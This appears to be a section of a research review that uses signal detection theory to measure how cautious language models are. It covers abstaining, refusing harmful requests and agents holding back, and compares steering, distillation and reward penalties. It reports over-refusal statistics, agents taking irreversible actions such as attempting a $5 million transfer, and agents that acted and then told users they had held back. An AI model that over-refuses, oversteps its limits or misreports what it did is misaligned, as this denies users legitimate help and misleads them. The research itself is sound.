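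Changing a model's criterion alone helps only if the criterion was in the wrong place. Changing the temperature or the prompt can also change sensitivity, so several research groups have instead tried to change caution by altering the model's internal computations or its training.

### A scale of evidence with a fixed zero

The criterion c is a distance from the midpoint between a test's two kinds of case, so its value depends on the test's examples. Dong and colleagues built the FLIPACT test to measure every model on one scale with the same zero. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise, with "yes" meaning act.

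A simple rule gives the right answer. The state of the object is a whole number v, with the goal at 0, so "slightly cold" is −1 and "very hot" is +2. Each tool has a direction δ, either +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3. Using the tool moves the state to v + δμ, and the evidence for acting is how much closer this brings the object to the goal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is "Yes" when ΔU is above zero and "No" otherwise. An ice bath cools by 2, so for someone who is very hot, ΔU = +2. For someone slightly cold, it moves the state from −1 to −3, so ΔU = −2. For someone slightly hot, it overshoots from +1 to −1, so ΔU = 0. Many of the 1,880 questions come in sets that pair two opposite tools with two opposite states, so answering them correctly requires using the state as well as the tool's effect. Language models labelled the tools' directions and strengths, but the rule determined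 every answer.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − k)])

The slope a measures sensitivity, since a model that can't distinguish good actions from bad ones has a flat curve. The criterion is the crossing point k, the level of evidence at which the fitted curve reaches 50% "Yes". A positive k means the model outputs "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

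They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, sensitivity generally rose with size. Sensitivity also correlated with d' on three of four other tests of when to act, at about 0.7 across 18 models. The criterion depended much less on size. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Most models were cautious. With reasoning mode off, k was well determined for 21 models and positive for 18 of them.

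The fitted curves are smoother than the behaviour they describe. The typical model answered "Yes" to 13–17% of harmful actions, 40% of those that left the object no closer to the goal, and 43–52% of helpful ones. Its answers depended on whether an action would do harm, but hardly at all on how much good it would do. In nine of the 21 models, the "Yes" rate never reached 50%, so k is an extrapolation for those models. The value of k also rises and falls almost exactly with c/d', so a cautious model will appear less cautious if its sensitivity improves, even if c stays the same. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and ranking of k.

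### Caution, or a preference for "No"?

A model that prefers the word "No" will look cautious whenever "Yes" means act. To separate this preference from real caution, Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models whether using the tool would be unwise, a mistake or something to avoid, so that "No" meant act. Real caution raises the crossing point under both wordings, while a preference for "No" raises it under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one. Half the sum of the two crossing points therefore measures caution about acting, and half the difference measures the word preference.

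For Qwen3.5-27B, these came to −0.17 and +3.24, so its apparent caution came entirely from a preference for "No". The same was true or nearly true of two smaller Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B. The other 12 models were still cautious after the correction.

A model's criterion on FLIPACT also poorly predicted its criterion on other tests. Across 18 models, the correlation between k and c was about zero on When2Call, which tests when to call a tool, and on QuestBench, which tests whether a model recognises that a problem lacks necessary information. The correlation was 0.19 on a third test and 0.51 on a fourth, but the latter fell to 0.21 when the three models with the lowest k were excluded.

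A model's caution can differ between tasks. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracy on When2Call but made opposite mistakes, with c values of 0.76 and −0.64. On FLIPACT, both were cautious, with crossing points of 2.91 and 1.85. Caution can also change with the available responses. JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text, had a c of −1.15 on When2Call when it judged only whether to call the tool, and 0.02 when it could also choose to ask for missing information. A developer should therefore measure caution on the task the assistant will do, with the same choice of responses.

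### Steering a model towards action

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates an answer, without changing its weights. Dong and colleagues recorded the activations about 60% of the way through the network for each FLIPACT question. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the model would answer "Yes" or "No". The classifier's weights define a direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations pushes the model towards "Yes". They did not use the correct answers to find the direction.

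On When2Call, steering moved c towards acting in all five models in the main experiment, but by very different amounts. For Mistral-Small-24B, c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and the model called the tool on 55% of examples instead of 37%. For phi-4, c changed by only 0.03, and the effect did not hold up when the steering strength was chosen on one half of the examples and tested on the other.

Before steering, Qwen3-8B missed 56 of the 300 calls it should have made. Steering recovered nine of these but lost two calls that the model had made correctly. It also added 21 unwarranted calls and removed one. Accuracy fell by about two points because the model had already been slightly too ready to call.

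The experiment is weaker evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. They also tested 11 more models, for a total of 16. Steering moved 11 of the 16 significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the checks, which included steering having a much larger effect than random directions of the same size.

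### Putting the change into the weights

Steering has to run every time the model is used. Distillation avoids this by training the model without steering (the student) to imitate the same model with steering (the teacher). Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the student gives each possible next word about the same probability as the teacher does. Dong and colleagues trained four students on half of FLIPACT and tested them on the other half. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the correct answers.

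| Model | Measure | Before | Distilled from steered copy | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Slope a | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| | Crossing point k | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| | Accuracy | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Slope a | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| | Crossing point k | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| | Accuracy | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12b | Slope a | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
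| | Crossing point k | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| | Accuracy | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-24B | Slope a | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| | Crossing point k | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 59% | 62% | 79% |

Distillation moved the criterion towards acting in all four models, though Gemma's change fell just short of the paper's standard for significance. The size of the shift was hard to control, and Qwen3-8B went from cautious to almost equally permissive. No model's slope changed significantly, but Mistral's fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and a test of whether the slopes had stayed practically the same was inconclusive for Mistral and Qwen3-8B. Five other tests give stronger evidence that the models could still tell cases apart about as well as before, since every student's AUC changed by no more than about 0.01.

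Training on correct answers changed both quantities. It raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 for distillation, because it more than doubled the slope in two models and raised it substantially in the others. But this gain appeared only on FLIPACT. On other tests, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by similar amounts.

The change in criterion did carry over to other benchmarks. Dong and colleagues tested the distilled students on six of them and could score 23 combinations of model and benchmark. In all 23, c moved towards acting, by between 0.04 (on When2Call) and 1.97 (on QuestBench). Balanced accuracy rose by one to six points in all ten combinations where the model had started out cautious. In the 13 where it had started out permissive, accuracy hardly changed or fell by up to four points, except for Mistral on When2Tool,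 where it fell by nearly ten. Mistral had already been acting in almost every case that called for it, so a further push could add little but false alarms.

On FLIPACT, most of the shift changed direction when the question was reversed, so the students had partly learned a preference for "Yes". Dong and colleagues therefore trained two more students to imitate a teacher whose only change was a fixed bonus for "Yes". On two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the students of the steered teachers moved further towards acting than these two did, so they had learned more than a word preference. But the differences in c were below 0.1, and for Qwen3-8B the bonus alone produced half to three quarters of the shift.

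Steering may be unnecessary when the answer is a single word or letter. A developer can instead use 50 labelled examples from a benchmark to choose a constant to add to one answer's score, which amounts to moving an external cut-off. Adding the constant did at least as well as steering tuned on the same examples in 19 of 20 combinations. The choice of direction matters more than the choice of method. Always steering towards action reduced balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations, while choosing the direction and strength from the 50 examples reduced it in only one.

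### Training with a penalty for errors

*Honesty over Accuracy* changed caution by changing the training reward. In reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, a model generates several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. The paper's method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty L.

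The table shows five versions of Qwen3.5-4B, each trained with a different penalty and tested on 2,538 hard problems from MATH. The values of d' and c are rough estimates that again use answers from the version trained without a penalty in place of the answers the others withheld. The last column gives the best criterion for each penalty, calculated from ln β/d'.

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | d' | c | Best c |
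|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1.6 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The criterion rose with the penalty and ended close to the best value in three of the four cases. Models that are only told the penalty rarely achieve this. Higher penalties probably didn't make the model worse at judging its answers, even though d' appeared to fall. On a z-ROC plot, the four versions lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 1.4, which a single ROC curve would produce if the underlying distributions had unequal widths. Versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on medical questions also form a nearly straight line, with a slope of about 0.7. In both cases, raising the penalty seems mainly to have moved the criterion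 along one curve.

It is harder to tell whether adding a penalty at all improved sensitivity, because the version without one abstained too rarely to show how well it could choose when to abstain. The paper's experiment with logic puzzles suggests that models learn where to abstain. Partway through training with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. Later it abstained on only about 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the hard ones. But the hard puzzles contained visibly more complicated statements, so the model may have learned to recognise difficult wording without becoming better at detecting its own errors.

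These changes came from training, not from the scoring rule in the prompt. Before penalty training, telling the medical model that it would lose 5 points for an error instead of 1 changed its abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%. The version trained with a penalty of 1 answered 54% of the questions, and the one trained with a penalty of 5 answered 7%. The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on nearly all of them. That is reasonable because its threshold for answering was 91%, and even the version with a penalty of 5 got only 87% of its answers right.

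A developer who wants several levels of caution may need several models. The researchers trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied by question and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only eight points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained versions.

*Honesty over Accuracy* also compared its versions with a model trained to state its confidence, using the cut-off appropriate to each penalty. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to just under 3% of problems, but the penalty-trained version got 63% right and the confidence-trained model 43%. The penalty-trained version seems to have better sensitivity, though the comparison may exaggerate its advantage. The confidence-trained model gave almost identical results with cut-offs of 67% and 83%, then lost nearly half its right answers at 91%. Its confidence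 ratings evidently clustered around a few values, so it might have done much better with a slightly different cut-off.

### Training the model or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an external check in one model, Qwen3-14B. Per 100 trivia questions, their separately trained scorer let through about 26 right answers and 4.5 wrong ones. The filter based on the model's own judgement let through 16 right and 4.6 wrong. Getting ten more right answers with almost the same number of errors is a gain in sensitivity, which a change of criterion could not have produced.

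The AUC supports this. It rose from 0.779 for the model's own judgement to 0.852 for the scorer, equivalent to a rise in d' from about 1.1 to 1.5 if the curves have equal width. When Terven and colleagues used the scorer's training labels to recalibrate the original judgement, the AUC stayed at 0.779, because rescaling a score doesn't change how it ranks the answers. The labels improved sensitivity only when the scorer used them to learn a new evidence variable.

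On NQ-Open, the scorer did worse than always abstaining. Its AUC there was 0.787, well above the 0.648 for the original judgement but below the scorer's AUC on trivia, so weaker sensitivity was at least part of the problem.

Reinforcement learning made the model itself more cautious. Terven and colleagues trained it in four ways, with three runs of each. With the threshold stated in the prompt, the original model answered 79% of the trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. The trained versions answered between 28% and 46%, and got 22% to 31% of those wrong. The results don't show whether sensitivity also improved, since nobody knows what the trained models would have answered when they abstained. The models also didn't learn to follow the threshold closely. One version was trained on each question with all three training thresholds and a reward that depended on the threshold stated. Raising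 the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only two percentage points. That version had the best average score of the four, 0.009 points per question, compared with 0.042 for the scorer.

The way the reward is calculated may explain part of this. Under the scoring described earlier, every answer loses an amount equal to the threshold, whether it is right or wrong. Training compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same question, so the deduction cancels out if every response is an answer. The deduction can therefore affect what the model learns only on questions where at least one of its responses is an abstention. Terven and colleagues did not establish that this caused the weak results, and they trained each version on only 504 questions, far fewer than *Honesty over Accuracy* used. Their experiment shows that a scorer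 was the better use of a small training budget, but not what longer reinforcement learning could achieve.

### Does learning to reason make models less cautious?

Reinforcement learning with no reward for abstaining is also a common way to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, such as those with missing information or false premises. Two models with extra reasoning training, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 24% figure comes from only these two pairs of models.

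The benchmark's main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, so it includes some replies that this report treats as hedges. Recall is a hit rate for holding back, and without the matching false-alarm rate it can't show whether the criterion or sensitivity changed. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, but some of their findings point to the criterion. The reasoning models often gave a definite final answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning, and a carefully written system prompt increased abstention.

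Other studies also suggest a change of criterion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but still fail to abstain. When Dong and colleagues switched reasoning mode on, sensitivity rose significantly only in models with four billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, the criterion moved towards acting. For Qwen3.5-27B, the crossing point fell from 2.67 to 1.57 while the slope hardly changed. Those larger models had been too cautious on FLIPACT, so the shift brought them closer to the right criterion there, but the same shift would do harm on unanswerable questions.

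*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) extended the comparison to six model families. Instruction-tuned models did better on questions that called for abstaining than on answerable ones, a difference that came from four of the six families. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining, relative to answering, than the instruction-tuned models did. A more liberal criterion would produce this pattern, but so would becoming better at solving the answerable questions. The reasoning models also wrote at length on questions where they should have abstained, and rewarding shorter reasoning improved their abstention.

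The loss of caution may therefore come from what training rewards rather than from reasoning itself. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. The resulting three-billion-parameter model abstained on more of these questions than a 32-billion-parameter model given examples in its prompt, and it remained competitive on answerable ones. If that result holds up, the smaller model's sensitivity to whether a question is answerable must have improved too, since a stricter criterion alone would have made it withhold more answers on both kinds of question.

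## Does the analysis extend to harmful requests and to agents that must decide whether to act?

Signal detection theory also applies when an assistant could do what the user asks but should hold back. A user may ask for instructions for making a weapon, or give an agent (an assistant that can use tools such as email or a booking system) a task that would go wrong. The signal becomes a harmful request or a task that should not go ahead, and the "yes" response becomes refusing or holding back. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and complying with it is a miss. Refusing a safe request, known as over-refusal, is a false alarm. For example, an assistant over-refuses if it won't explain how to kill a process on a computer because the word "kill" sounds dangerous.

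The values of c in this section have the opposite sign from the published ones, so that a positive c still means caution.

When harmful requests are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful, and that an assistant refuses 82% of the harmful ones and 7% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 82 harmful and 693 safe ones, so about nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. A test set can hide this problem if most of its requests are harmful, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's set of 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

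### Refusing is a different decision from abstaining

Whether an assistant should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right, but whether it should refuse a harmful request depends on what someone could do with the answer. A right answer to a harmful request usually does more damage than a wrong one, so the assistant's high confidence in an answer is no reason to give it.

The costs also differ. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, D the damage from complying if it is, and B the loss from refusing if it isn't. Refusing is better when qD > (1 − q)B, which means when

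q > B/(B + D)

If the damage is 99 times the loss, the assistant should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. The damage and the loss need not depend on the penalty for a factual error, so the same assistant could be right to refuse at a low risk of harm but abstain only at a high risk of error, or the reverse.

Studies of refusal can mistakenly count abstentions as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) included requests for a single verdict, which gave the user nothing to misuse. The paper classed 53 of 60 refusals to these requests as epistemic, meaning they concerned what the model could know.

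It is less clear whether models have a separate criterion for each decision. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had a question the model couldn't answer, a harmful request, and an acceptable version of each. They compared a model's activations on each problem prompt with those on its acceptable version, and averaged the differences to get one direction for abstaining and one for refusing. In six models, the cosine similarity of the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. A classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the questions separated the requests with 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50%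 expected from guessing.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the similarity between the directions for missing knowledge and harm was 0.19. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Son and colleagues matched their unanswerable and harmful prompts in topic and wording, and many of the unanswerable ones were on sensitive matters, such as finding a phone number. Itai and colleagues compared trivia questions with harmful instructions.

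Even the smaller overlap affected the model's behaviour. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction from the model's activations, the model stopped saying that it didn't recognise an invented film character and named a non-existent actress who had played her. Steering along the missing-knowledge direction also changed how often the model refused harmful requests. Steering a model to reduce over-refusal may therefore increase hallucination, and steering it to reduce needless abstention may weaken refusals. Both studies used small models, and neither measured whether the criteria for the two decisions move together in ordinary use.

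### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, each built around one priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity. The vague prompts only named the priority, the explicit prompts added when it applied, and the clearest prompts also included what to do in uncertain cases.

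The table gives each factor's partial η² for d' and c. Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains once the variation explained by the other factors is set aside.

| Factor | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Models differed greatly in both sensitivity and criterion, but prompts explained much more of the variation in criterion than in sensitivity. The average c was −0.55 with prompts that put answering first and −0.30 with prompts that put refusing first. At a d' of 2.4, close to the average, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The shift of 0.25 is small compared with the shift of up to 2.7 that Zong and colleagues' prompts produced in GPT-5 mini's criterion for answering factual questions.

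The η² figures make the contrast between c and d' look larger than it is. The largest difference in c between prompt families was 0.25, but d' also differed by 0.21 between the prompts that put answering first and those that put evidence first. Random errors in z(H) and z(FA) enter d' in full and c at half their size, so d' is noisier and a shift of the same size explains less of its variation. Stronger evidence for the contrast is that all 13 models refused more readily with the refusal prompts than with the answering prompts, whereas the differences in d' went in different directions across models. Clarity also affected c more than d' in raw units. From the vaguest to the clearest prompts, c rose by 0.14, while average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

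Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on all 850 requests, but tested the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 each. The newest models' sensitivities, between 2.88 and 4.08, therefore can't be ranked against those of the open models. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis for all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of them unsafe. Prompt family again explained more of the variation in the criterion c (0.215) than in sensitivity d' (0.060).

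### Can a model predict its own refusals?

If models could predict their own refusals, a developer could send the uncertain cases to a person. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The study used 300 requests at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. The signal is the model's own refusal, whether or not the request deserved one, so a model that refused everything and predicted every refusal would score perfectly. A positive c means that the model is biased toward predicting refusal.

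| Model | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | −0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | −0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 0.86 | 80.0% |

Gondil describes Sonnet 4.5 as an improvement on Sonnet 4, and its predictions were more accurate. But its d' was slightly lower, so the gain came from a better-placed criterion. Sonnet 4 had wrongly predicted 60 refusals and missed only three. Llama had nearly the same sensitivity as Sonnet 4.5 but made far more errors, because it predicted refusal much too often. Llama's published figures are slightly inconsistent, though either error rate would show a strong bias. Its d' and c imply false alarms on about 22% of the requests it went on to answer, but it was wrong on 31% of those it almost always answered.

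Sensitivity was much lower for requests that a model refused only some of the time, with d' between 0.5 and 2.1. The high overall values come largely from distinguishing requests that a model nearly always refuses from those it nearly always answers. If small changes in wording alter what a model does, it can't reliably predict its own behaviour, even with good self-knowledge. Sonnet 4 was wrong on 9.0% of the requests Gondil had classed as borderline, the middle of the harm scale, and on 20.7% of those classed as likely harmful. The models almost never refused the borderline requests, which made their behaviour easy to predict, but they refused 57% of the likely harmful ones.

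Confidence ratings were useful for only some of the models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right on only 76.3% of its most confident predictions, below its overall accuracy.

### Agents that should not act

AgentAbstain, the test by Liu and colleagues, mostly concerns well-meant tasks that an agent should not carry out as given. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or conflicting records. In one example, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent checks that a seat is available before cancelling. Several models cancelled first, then found they couldn't rebook.

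The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or never acts scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model leaned towards acting, though Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 barely did. The table shows the share of each kind of task that selected models handled correctly.

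| Model | d' | c | Sound tasks | Tasks calling for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.39 | −0.04 | 74% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | −0.13 | 77% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | −0.47 | 87% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | −0.49 | 82% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | −0.76 | 87% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | −0.85 | 92% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | −0.56 | 90% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | −0.29 | 80% | 66% |
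| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | −0.01 | 76% | 79% |

The newer DeepSeek and GPT models both did better on sound tasks and worse on those calling for restraint, but for different reasons. DeepSeek's sensitivity hardly changed, while its criterion moved 0.27 towards acting. Liu and colleagues suggest that training which rewards action would produce this pattern. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling the two kinds of task apart, but it was also readier to act, which masked part of the gain. The published d' and c imply that GPT-5.4 held back on about 71% of the tasks that called for restraint and 21% of the sound ones, compared with 66% and 9% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had kept GPT-5.4's criterion, it would have held back on about 78% and 15%, better than GPT-5.4 on both.

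The Claude and Gemini rows are harder to interpret as progress over time because the newer models are also larger, and either difference could explain the higher d'.

Liu and colleagues also added a clause about restraint to the system prompt. In the mild version, they told the agent that it may ask a question or decline if something is unclear. In the strong version, they told it to check that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and to stop if any check failed.

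| Model | Clause | d' | c | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | −0.85 | 40% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | −0.42 | 56% |
| | Strong | 1.90 | −0.24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | −0.76 | 37% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | −0.38 | 48% |
| | Strong | 1.80 | −0.40 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | −0.01 | 59% |
| | Mild | 1.79 | 0.34 | 56% |
| | Strong | 1.77 | 0.65 | 51% |

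The two models that had been too ready to act improved greatly. Opus 4.7 started with an almost neutral criterion, and the same clauses made it too cautious. For DeepSeek, the strong clause produced about the same criterion as the mild one but a much higher d', so it did more than encourage caution. It specified what to look for, and an agent that checks for contradictions gets evidence it would otherwise lack. The gain may be smaller in practice, because Liu and colleagues wrote the strong clause knowing which kinds of problem the test contained.

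An agent's sensitivity depends partly on what it checks. In the standard theory, the observer receives one piece of evidence and then decides, but an agent gathers evidence as it works. Some of the problems in AgentAbstain become visible only when a tool returns a result. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the result that showed the problem but carried on. In 23%, it never found the problem. DeepSeek V3.2 missed the problem in about a fifth of its runs, while the GPT-5 models almost always found it. Models with a low d' could therefore need different improvements, either more thorough checking or better use of the results.

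The models also didn't adjust to how much harm a mistake could do. A mistaken email or deletion may be impossible to undo, so the criterion for acting should be stricter for tasks that change something than for tasks that only ask for a report. On the tasks calling for restraint, the models declined or asked a question in 63% of runs when the task would change something and 62% when it only asked for a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account and failed only because the balance was too low.

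### Where two categories are not enough

Harm comes in degrees, but calculating d' and c requires dividing requests into two groups. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of risk instead. It contains 47 sets of protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target protein is benign, borderline or dual-use, meaning that the work could serve research or do harm. Refusal rates for 19 models on identical requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 separated the levels of risk best but ranked only seventh by refusal rate, so refusing more did not mean discriminating better.

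Their measure of discrimination, Youden's J, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It can fall because sensitivity has dropped or because the criterion has moved away from the midpoint, so we can't tell from J which caused the 65% drop they report for Claude Opus 4.7 compared with earlier versions. The word "hit" is also questionable here, because a refused dual-use request raises J even if a legitimate researcher sent it. Weidener and colleagues also report that nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which suggests that they came from the service around the model. In that case, d' and c describe the whole service, and retraining the model might not change them.

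People often disagree about which requests are harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators who relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, agreed with 72.5% of the original labels. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If half of the prompts with matching labels were harmful, a model that matched the new annotators perfectly would have a d' of only about 1.2 against the original labels. Measured differences between models can therefore reflect which annotators' labels each model matches. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) identifies three sources of disagreement: mistakes in applying the instructions, unclear policies and differences in values. More careful labelling would reduce only the first, and clearer policies would reduce only the second.

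A harmful request doesn't always get a harmful response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that only 18 of 509 prompts drew a harmful response from all seven models it tested. Annotators still disagree when they judge responses instead of prompts. One of the paper's two human annotators marked 161 prompt-response pairs as harmful, and the other marked 103. It can be much easier to agree on whether a response is a refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators agreed on this for 183 of 185 responses to harmful requests.

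The same difficulty arises when a response is neither a plain refusal nor full compliance. About a third of the responses in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study were clarifying questions. Their calculation of d' counts these as non-refusals, along with safe help, such as declining the dangerous part of a request and offering an alternative. A model that recognises a harmful request and responds in either way is scored as having missed it, so its d' understates how well it recognises harm. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts effective safe redirection as a refusal, so safe help of this kind would be a hit there. The automatic judge in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study also often failed to identify safe help. Of 27 responses that a human rater put in this category, the judge agreed on five and classed 15 as compliance.

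AgentAbstain has a similar problem with agents that stop without saying why. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing, even though the agent took no harmful action. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 38% of the runs that called for restraint. Counting these stops as successes would raise its score from 34% to 58% of pairs. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back.

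How researchers classify partial refusals can reverse a ranking. Gondil counted them as refusals, and on that basis GPT-5.2 scored 88.9% at predicting its own behaviour, while Llama scored 80.0% at predicting its own. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8% and Llama barely changed, at 79.7%. Researchers who reduce responses to two categories can calculate d' and c both ways to show how much their results depend on this choice.

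## When should an assistant hedge?

An assistant that can only answer or abstain must either present a 70% guess as fact or keep it back. Hedging offers a middle course. As before, let a plain right answer earn 1 point, a plain wrong one lose L points and an abstention earn 0. A hedged answer earns h points when it is right and loses m when it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average scores are:

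- plain answer: p − (1 − p)L
- hedged answer: ph − (1 − p)m
- abstention: 0

Hedging beats abstaining when ph > (1 − p)m, which means when

p > m/(h + m)

A plain answer beats a hedged one when p(1 − h) > (1 − p)(L − m). The hedge costs 1 − h if the answer is right and saves L − m if it is wrong. Solving for p gives

p > (L − m)/(1 − h + L − m)

Hedging has a place only if the threshold for hedging is below the threshold for answering plainly. Written as odds, this means m/h < (L − m)/(1 − h), which simplifies to

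m < hL

A hedge that halves the reward for a right answer must therefore more than halve the loss from a wrong one.

With L = 3, h = 0.7 and m = 0.5, hL is 2.1, which is greater than m, so hedging is sometimes the best choice. The thresholds are 0.5/1.2, or 42%, and 2.5/2.8, or 89%. The assistant should abstain when its probability of being right is below 42%, hedge between 42% and 89%, and answer plainly above 89%. Without the option to hedge, it would switch from abstaining to answering at 75%, so hedging replaces some abstentions and some plain answers. The table applies these thresholds to the earlier case of 1,000 questions, with d' = 1.5 and 600 right candidate answers.

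| Response | Chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Above 89% | 208 | 12 | 173 |
| Hedged answer | 42% to 89% | 328 | 148 | 155 |
| Abstention | Below 42% | 64 | 240 | 0 |

The total, from unrounded values, is 329 points, compared with 233 for the best policy without hedging. The assistant achieves this by using two criteria (c = −0.49 and c = 1.14) instead of one on the same scale of evidence, without needing more knowledge or better judgement of its own answers. Confidence ratings work the same way, with four criteria for a scale from 1 to 5.

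### What makes a hedge worth using

The values of h and m depend on how readers respond to a hedge. Suppose that when the assistant hedges, readers act on a fraction a of the right answers they would otherwise have acted on, and a fraction b of the wrong ones. If they gain or lose only by acting, then h = a and m = bL, and the condition m < hL becomes b < a.

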